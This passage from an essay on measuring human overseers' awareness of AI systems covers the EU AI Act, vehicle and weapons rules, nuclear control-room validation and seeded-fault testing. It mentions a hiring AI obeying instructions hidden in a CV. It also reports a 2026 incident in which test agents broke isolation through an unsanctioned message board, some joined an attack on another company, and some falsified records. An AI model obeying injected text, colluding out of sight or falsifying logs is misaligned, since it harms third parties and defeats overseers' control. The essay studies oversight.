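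A commander can therefore exercise the judgment hours before an attack, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon. A test of what an operator knows at the moment of firing could miss that judgment. A more useful test would cover what the commander knew when authorising the attack, such as whether civilians were in the area and how long the weapon would stay active. In an exercise, examiners could check the commander's answers against the ground truth. But the score would show only how well the commander knew the facts behind the decision, not whether the decision was good.

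The directive is more specific about what should support that judgment. It calls for realistic testing of the weapons, training in their capabilities and limits, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Realistic exercises with the people who will use the weapons would be good evidence for all three. An awareness score could help show whether the controls keep operators informed, but not whether the amount of human judgment was appropriate.

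### How "remain aware" could turn into blame

Suppose the hiring system wrongly rejects 40 qualified applicants, and the recruiter, who has 90 seconds for each application, approves every rejection. The provider shows that she signed a training slide on automation bias, and her employer concludes that she failed to remain aware. Nobody asks about the time limit. The employer's explanation is circular because the only evidence for it is that she approved the rejections.

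Article 14 doesn't support this conclusion, because it requires the provider to enable the overseer's awareness and places no duty on her to be aware. Article 26 makes her employer responsible for giving her competence, authority and support. The Act's fines for breaking these duties fall on providers and deployers, and for large companies can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employee is not a deployer, but a self-employed professional who uses a high-risk system at work can be both deployer and overseer.

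Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. These logs could help the recruiter show that her colleagues made the same mistakes at the same pace, but they may have been deleted if a complaint arrives a year later. The Act doesn't give her a defence of her own, so whether she loses her job or faces a negligence claim depends mostly on national law.

Laux and Ruschemeier also criticize the Act for mentioning automation bias only in the provider's duties, when the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and tiredness. They argue that deployers should share the duty. Otherwise, the provider can blame the working conditions and the deployer can blame the software, which leaves the recruiter as the easiest person for both to blame.

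Regulation 157 protects the driver better because it requires the car to detect that she has become unavailable, rather than relying on her to notice. The car must then warn her and stop if she doesn't respond. It must also record when the system was on and when it requested that she take over, so an investigator can tell whether she or the car was in control. The protection is weaker once she responds. If she takes the wheel after two seconds and hits the van, the record will show that she was driving, but not whether she had time to notice the van.

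Directive 3000.09 spreads responsibility more widely. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so the operator is not the only person who answers for a bad design. But the directive also requires commanders and operators to act with "appropriate care" without specifying how much care or judgment is enough, so an investigator who already knows that a strike killed civilians can easily decide that there was too little of both. A record, made before the strike, of what the commander knew and why the weapon seemed suitable would let the investigator judge more than the outcome.

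## Setting and testing an awareness requirement for AI overseers

The AI Act, Regulation 157 and Directive 3000.09 don't include an awareness score, so a regulator or employer who wanted to require one would have to design it. They would have to list the failures the overseer must catch, work out what she has to know to catch them, write questions with checkable answers, set a pass mark, and test whether people who pass catch more failures. At each step, at least one objection to situation awareness becomes a practical problem.

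### Naming the failures

The recruiter's employer could start with ways the hiring system might go wrong that a person could notice in time. Here are four, with the knowledge each one calls for:

| Failure | What the recruiter must know | Possible question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system marks down qualified people for career breaks | Why it rejected this applicant | Would it still reject her without the break? | Running the system again on an altered CV |
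| A data feed breaks and qualifications arrive blank | That rejections have jumped | What share has it rejected since lunch, and is that normal? | The system's log |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV and the system obeys them | That the ranking doesn't fit the CV | Which of the top five has the least relevant experience? | Experts who have read all five CVs |
| The system attaches one applicant's score to another's file | Whose score is on the screen | Which CV produced this score? | The original files |

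Whoever writes this list decides what counts as good oversight, a problem that Dekker, Hummerdal and Smith called normativism. A provider may leave out the failures its system is prone to, and an employer may leave out those that take a long time to check. At least one of the people writing the list should therefore have no stake in the system's success. The group should also finish the list before the system goes into use, so that hindsight doesn't influence it.

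An awareness requirement makes most sense for the failures on the list that no cheap alarm can catch, such as the unfair treatment of career breaks. By contrast, software can monitor the rejection rate and sound an alarm within minutes. Once the employer installs that alarm, asking the recruiter about the rate only tests her memory for a number she no longer needs.

### Working out what the overseer must know

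A requirement to "understand the system" is too vague to test. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, Sanneman and Shah propose that designers use Endsley's three levels to work out what users need to know, and then choose explanations of the AI's behavior that supply it. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), which adapts the framework to self-driving cars, describes the levels as knowing what the AI decided, why it decided that, and what it will decide in the next similar case. The recruiter might know that the system rejected applicant 212, that it did so because of a three-year career break, and that it will probably reject applicant 230 for the same reason.

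This partly answers the folk-model complaint, because each part is specific enough to be proved wrong. But all three parts are about the AI, so the recruiter could get them all right without knowing that applicant 212 spent those three years running a clinic and is the best candidate of the day.

Endsley's 2023 framework for human-AI teams is broader. *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a talk on the same subject, divides what people need to know into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. For the recruiter, these would mean knowing about the applicants, the hiring system, and who is handling what, such as whether a colleague has already checked the morning's rejections.

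A broader list covers more of the job, but it makes it easier, after a failure, to find something the recruiter didn't know. The list of failures can limit this problem. If knowing a fact wouldn't help her catch any of those failures, the examiner should leave it out of the test, and an investigator should be slow to blame her for not knowing it.

### Writing the questions

Questions about why the system did something are the hardest to mark, because often nobody has a record of the reason. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a rejection that has little to do with how it reached the decision. Marking the recruiter's answers against such explanations would only test whether the recruiter had read them.

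It is safer to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. The provider can remove the career break from the CV, run the system again and see whether it still rejects the applicant. The provider may have to repeat this several times, since some systems can give different answers to the same CV. The examiner can also check predictions by asking the overseer which of two applicants the system will reject, then running it on both.

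The test must also take place while the recruiter is overseeing the system. A recruiter who knows her applicants well when she reads every CV may, like the people Festa and colleagues tested, know much less about them when the system reads the CVs first. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes a version of SAGAT adapted for people working with an AI, and acknowledges that interrupting the task makes the test highly intrusive.

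The dispute over what a score measures is a practical problem here, because a recruiter who hadn't thought about career breaks at all that day may work out the right answer as soon as the examiner mentions one. Including applicants whose breaks made no difference would help, since a recruiter who guesses that breaks always matter would get those wrong.

The examiner should report a separate result for each failure because of the problem that critics called elementarism. With only an overall score, a recruiter could get 90 per cent without knowing that qualifications are arriving blank.

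### Setting a pass mark

Reporting results separately for each failure leaves only a few questions per result, and one person's score is imprecise even with 30 questions. A strict pass mark for individuals would therefore give many people the wrong result. Nuclear regulators, who have long asked for awareness measures, mostly avoid this problem by using the scores to judge the control room instead of the operator.

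The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews control rooms using NUREG-0711, its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*. The current version dates from 2012, and O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to it for detailed review procedures. The guide is not law. The NRC's new rule for advanced reactors requires only that designs reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, and leaves the details to guidance that reviewers can scale to the plant.

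Under NUREG-0711, a company that wants approval for a control room has crews operate a realistic simulator of it in normal and accident conditions. For each scenario, the company has to measure the crew's awareness, workload and performance, as well as the plant's performance. The guide defines awareness much as Endsley does.

The company must also state a criterion for every measure and declare whether the measure is pass-fail or diagnostic. Pass-fail measures determine whether the design is acceptable, and diagnostic ones help explain errors. So the guide requires the company to measure awareness but doesn't require it to pass or fail a design on those measures.

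In at least one important case, an awareness score was used as a diagnostic measure. NuScale, an American company, designed a small nuclear plant that relies more on automation than existing plants do. It measured awareness with a questionnaire and expert observers, and set a minimum score. In the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* review, the staff accepted that minimum as a reasonable threshold for "triggering a more indepth evaluation" of whether the design had a problem. The details of the criteria are redacted in the public version of the review, so outsiders can't judge whether the minimum was sensible.

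Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation*, followed the same guide when a US plant replaced its turbine controls. They called situation awareness "a widely used but highly debated concept" and found few or no awareness measures with substantial validation for control rooms. Pausing the tests to question operators would have taken too many resources for such a small upgrade, so they used ratings from observers and from the operators themselves. They decided in advance that self-ratings alone could not determine whether the new controls were acceptable.

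One crew worked through 11 planned scenarios in about two days, and Braarud and colleagues concluded that it had "sufficient situation awareness". The evidence is weak because the observers rated awareness, task performance and teamwork on the same form while watching the same events. A crew that handled a scenario well would probably look aware too, which is a mild case of the circularity Flach described.

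An AI regulator could still copy several parts of the nuclear procedure. People who had no part in the design run the tests, although the NRC allowed NuScale an exception with safeguards against bias. Operators don't train on the test scenarios. If two measures of awareness disagree, the company has to find out why. The guide also lists construct validity as a property of a good measure but defines it in one sentence, so applicants and reviewers have to decide for themselves what would demonstrate it.

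The guide allows a criterion to be based on engineering analysis, the performance of an existing system, norms from many earlier systems, or expert judgement. Nobody has an engineering analysis that shows how much a recruiter must know, and norms don't exist yet for most AI systems, so comparison with the existing system is the most practical basis. The employer could require recruiters to know at least as much about their applicants with the hiring system as they did without it. If ten recruiters fell short, the employer would look first at the screen, the training and the 90-second time limit.

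### Testing whether those who pass catch more

A pass mark is only useful if the people who reach it catch more of the system's errors than those who don't. If test scores correlated with error-catching at 0.26, the average in other research, and half the recruiters passed, about two in five of those who passed would still be in the worse half at catching errors.

The correlation could be higher for questions that target particular failures, as Endsley and Sasangohar would expect. The employer can test this by comparing matched and mismatched pairs, as in the proposed driving study. Recruiters who know why the system rejects people should be better at catching unfair rejections, but not much better at spotting scores in the wrong file.

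An overseer also needs more than knowledge. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight: enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A recruiter may know that qualifications are arriving blank and still approve the rejections because she is exhausted, her bonus depends on speed, or only her manager can stop the system. If recruiters who pass the quiz catch no more errors than the rest, the employer should check these conditions before writing a harder quiz.

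Giving overseers more information can make them worse at the job. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* reports two experiments in which people worked with an AI partner. In the first, explanations of the AI's behaviour improved awareness. In the second, they helped novices but made experts perform worse, apparently because the effort of attending to the explanations outweighed their benefit. An employer who bought an explanation tool to raise overseers' quiz scores could therefore succeed in that and still make oversight worse.

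Recent experiments have started to measure more of these outcomes together. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) examines how different explanations affect performance, workload, trust and awareness in a simulator. This kind of design can show whether the explanations that raise awareness also raise performance. But overall performance is a poor measure of how well a person catches the AI's errors. If a hiring system is right 95 per cent of the time, a recruiter who approves all its recommendations will also be right 95 per cent of the time but will catch none of its errors.

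So far, few experiments seem to measure what overseers know and separately count the AI errors they catch. Such experiments could be fairly simple. If people who pass the quiz miss 10 per cent of errors and people who fail miss 20 per cent, a study with one planted error per person would need about 200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. It would need fewer people if each person saw more errors.

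### Seeding faults instead

If the employer has to plant errors to validate the quiz, he might not need the quiz. These planted errors are called seeded faults, and a tester places them in a system's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The method is close to what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, because it records what people do without relying on a theory of awareness.

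The test needs a lot of faults. Suppose the recruiter catches all 30 that the employer plants. If she really missed 9.5 per cent of faults, she would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.905 to the power of 30). Her perfect score therefore shows, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, only that her miss rate is below about 10 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, she would have to catch about 300 faults without a miss. A single miss in the first 30 would raise the upper limit on her miss rate from about 10 per cent to about 15 per cent.

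If one in every 50 applications contained a planted fault, the recruiter would see six faults a day and take 50 working days to see 300. The employer could finish the test in five days by giving 30 faults to each of ten recruiters. If they caught every fault, their average miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent, though one recruiter could still be much worse than the others. As in the nuclear tests, it is easier to judge the whole arrangement than one person.

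Planting faults more often would also make the test quicker, but it would change what the test measures. In a 2005 experiment led by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, people searched pictures for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A recruiter who sees a planted fault every few minutes will probably be better at finding faults than one who sees a real fault every few weeks.

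The employer also has to count false alarms, because a recruiter who overrules every decision will catch every fault. The employer should use invented applicants and remove them afterwards, so that a planted error doesn't keep a real person from getting a job.

The most serious limitation is that nobody can plant a failure they haven't thought of. Suppose 80 per cent of the system's real failures resemble the planted ones, and the recruiter misses 1 per cent of those. The other 20 per cent are unfamiliar, and she misses 60 per cent of them. Her true miss rate is almost 13 per cent, but even a very long test would estimate it at about 1 per cent. Variety matters for the same reason. A test with 30 faults that all involve career breaks gives very little evidence of whether she would catch misplaced scores. If the 30 are divided equally among three kinds, a perfect score shows only that her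 miss rate for each kind is below about 26 per cent.

This limitation is the best argument for testing awareness as well. A recruiter who keeps track of why the system rejects people may notice when it starts rejecting them for a reason that nobody listed. That prediction is plausible, and it could be tested. One team would write the awareness quiz, and another would secretly plant kinds of fault that the first team had never discussed. If recruiters with high quiz scores caught more of those faults, the employer could learn something from awareness scores that he could not learn from his usual seeded faults.

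Awareness questions can also help to explain a miss. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, point out that measures of how well a mission went are often not enough to show designers what to improve. Two recruiters may each miss five faults for different reasons. One didn't know that scores were landing in the wrong files, so she needs a better screen. The other knew but had no time to check, so she needs fewer applications. But Pina and colleagues also found that they had often collected redundant measures, which rose and fell together, in their own laboratory's experiments. An employer should add awareness questions where the answer would change what he does next.

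### When nobody knows the right answers

A quiz needs an answer key, and a seeded-fault test needs someone who can tell a fault from normal behaviour. Both are manageable to provide for one hiring system that handles 300 applications a day, but much harder when many AI agents work at once, faster than anyone can follow.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large cybersecurity test in which AI agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 later took part in an attack on another company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. The recruiter would need 233 working days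 to read them at 90 seconds each.

If an examiner had paused an overseer's work in the middle of this and asked whether the agents were working in isolation, the correct answer on her key would have been "yes", based on how OpenAI had set up the test. An overseer who had noticed the messages and answered "no" would have been right but marked wrong. Dekker's side objected on philosophical grounds to the belief in one true situation, which they called objectivism. The practical problem is worse for an awareness requirement, because there was a fact about whether the agents were communicating, but the people who would have written the key didn't know it.

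Even afterwards, the investigators could not compile a complete answer key. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them extremely long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, although the falsifications the investigators found were small. Wijk and colleagues believe they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. That is enough for a useful account of the incident, but not for reliably marking an overseer's answer about what a particular agent was doing at a particular moment.

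An examiner in this position can restrict the quiz to facts recorded by separate equipment that the agents can't reach. She can replay past incidents that investigators have worked out, and see how soon an overseer notices that something is wrong. She can also ask how sure the overseer is, as Edgar and colleagues do, and give credit for admitting that a question can't be answered from the records. An overseer who knows that she can't tell what the agents are doing is better placed to stop them than one who is confident and wrong.

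Trying to write the answer key can show that the requirement is impossible to meet. This is the case if the people who built the system can't say how anyone would know that a listed failure was happening, however well an overseer does on the other questions. What Pew called attainable awareness is then less than the job requires, and training can't fix that. The operator would have to run fewer agents, slow them down, keep better records, or install limits that work even if nobody notices a problem.

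### Whether AI makes "loss of SA" less relevant

De Winter and Eisma argue that the traditional "loss of SA" narrative is becoming "less interesting and relevant" because AI increasingly serves as an aid that enriches people's thinking. They also think researchers can now use AI to predict performance directly from large amounts of data, without needing constructs such as awareness.

In their demonstration, an AI model rated pictures of nine instrument dials from a 1949 study, and its ratings correlated strongly with how often 176 people had misread each dial. A designer could use such ratings to discard the worst screens for an overseer before testing any on people. This evidence is limited, since there were only nine dials and the old results may have been in the model's training data.

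Their remark is reasonable when a reliable AI is helping someone with a task. A driver whose car warns her about every merging van has less need to keep track of the ramp herself. The remark is much less convincing when the person's job is to catch an AI's mistakes, because the AI helping them may have the same faults. The METR investigators could not have covered so much material without AI, but the model they used was one of those involved in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

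De Winter and Eisma have a better point about the word "loss". Someone assigned to watch 1,200 agents never had a full picture of what the agents were doing, so it would be wrong to say afterwards that she lost it. As people hand over more work to AI, it matters more what she could have known and whether that would have been enough for her to intervene.

Predicting performance without the construct of situation awareness is useful for some purposes. An employer could train a model on the recruiter's decision times, the hour of day and the number of applications waiting, and use it to flag decisions for a second check. The employer would still need seeded faults, or some other record of known misses, to train it. The model might predict that the recruiter is likely to miss an error at half past four without showing whether she needs a break or a better screen, and it would be least reliable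 for kinds of failure absent from the data.
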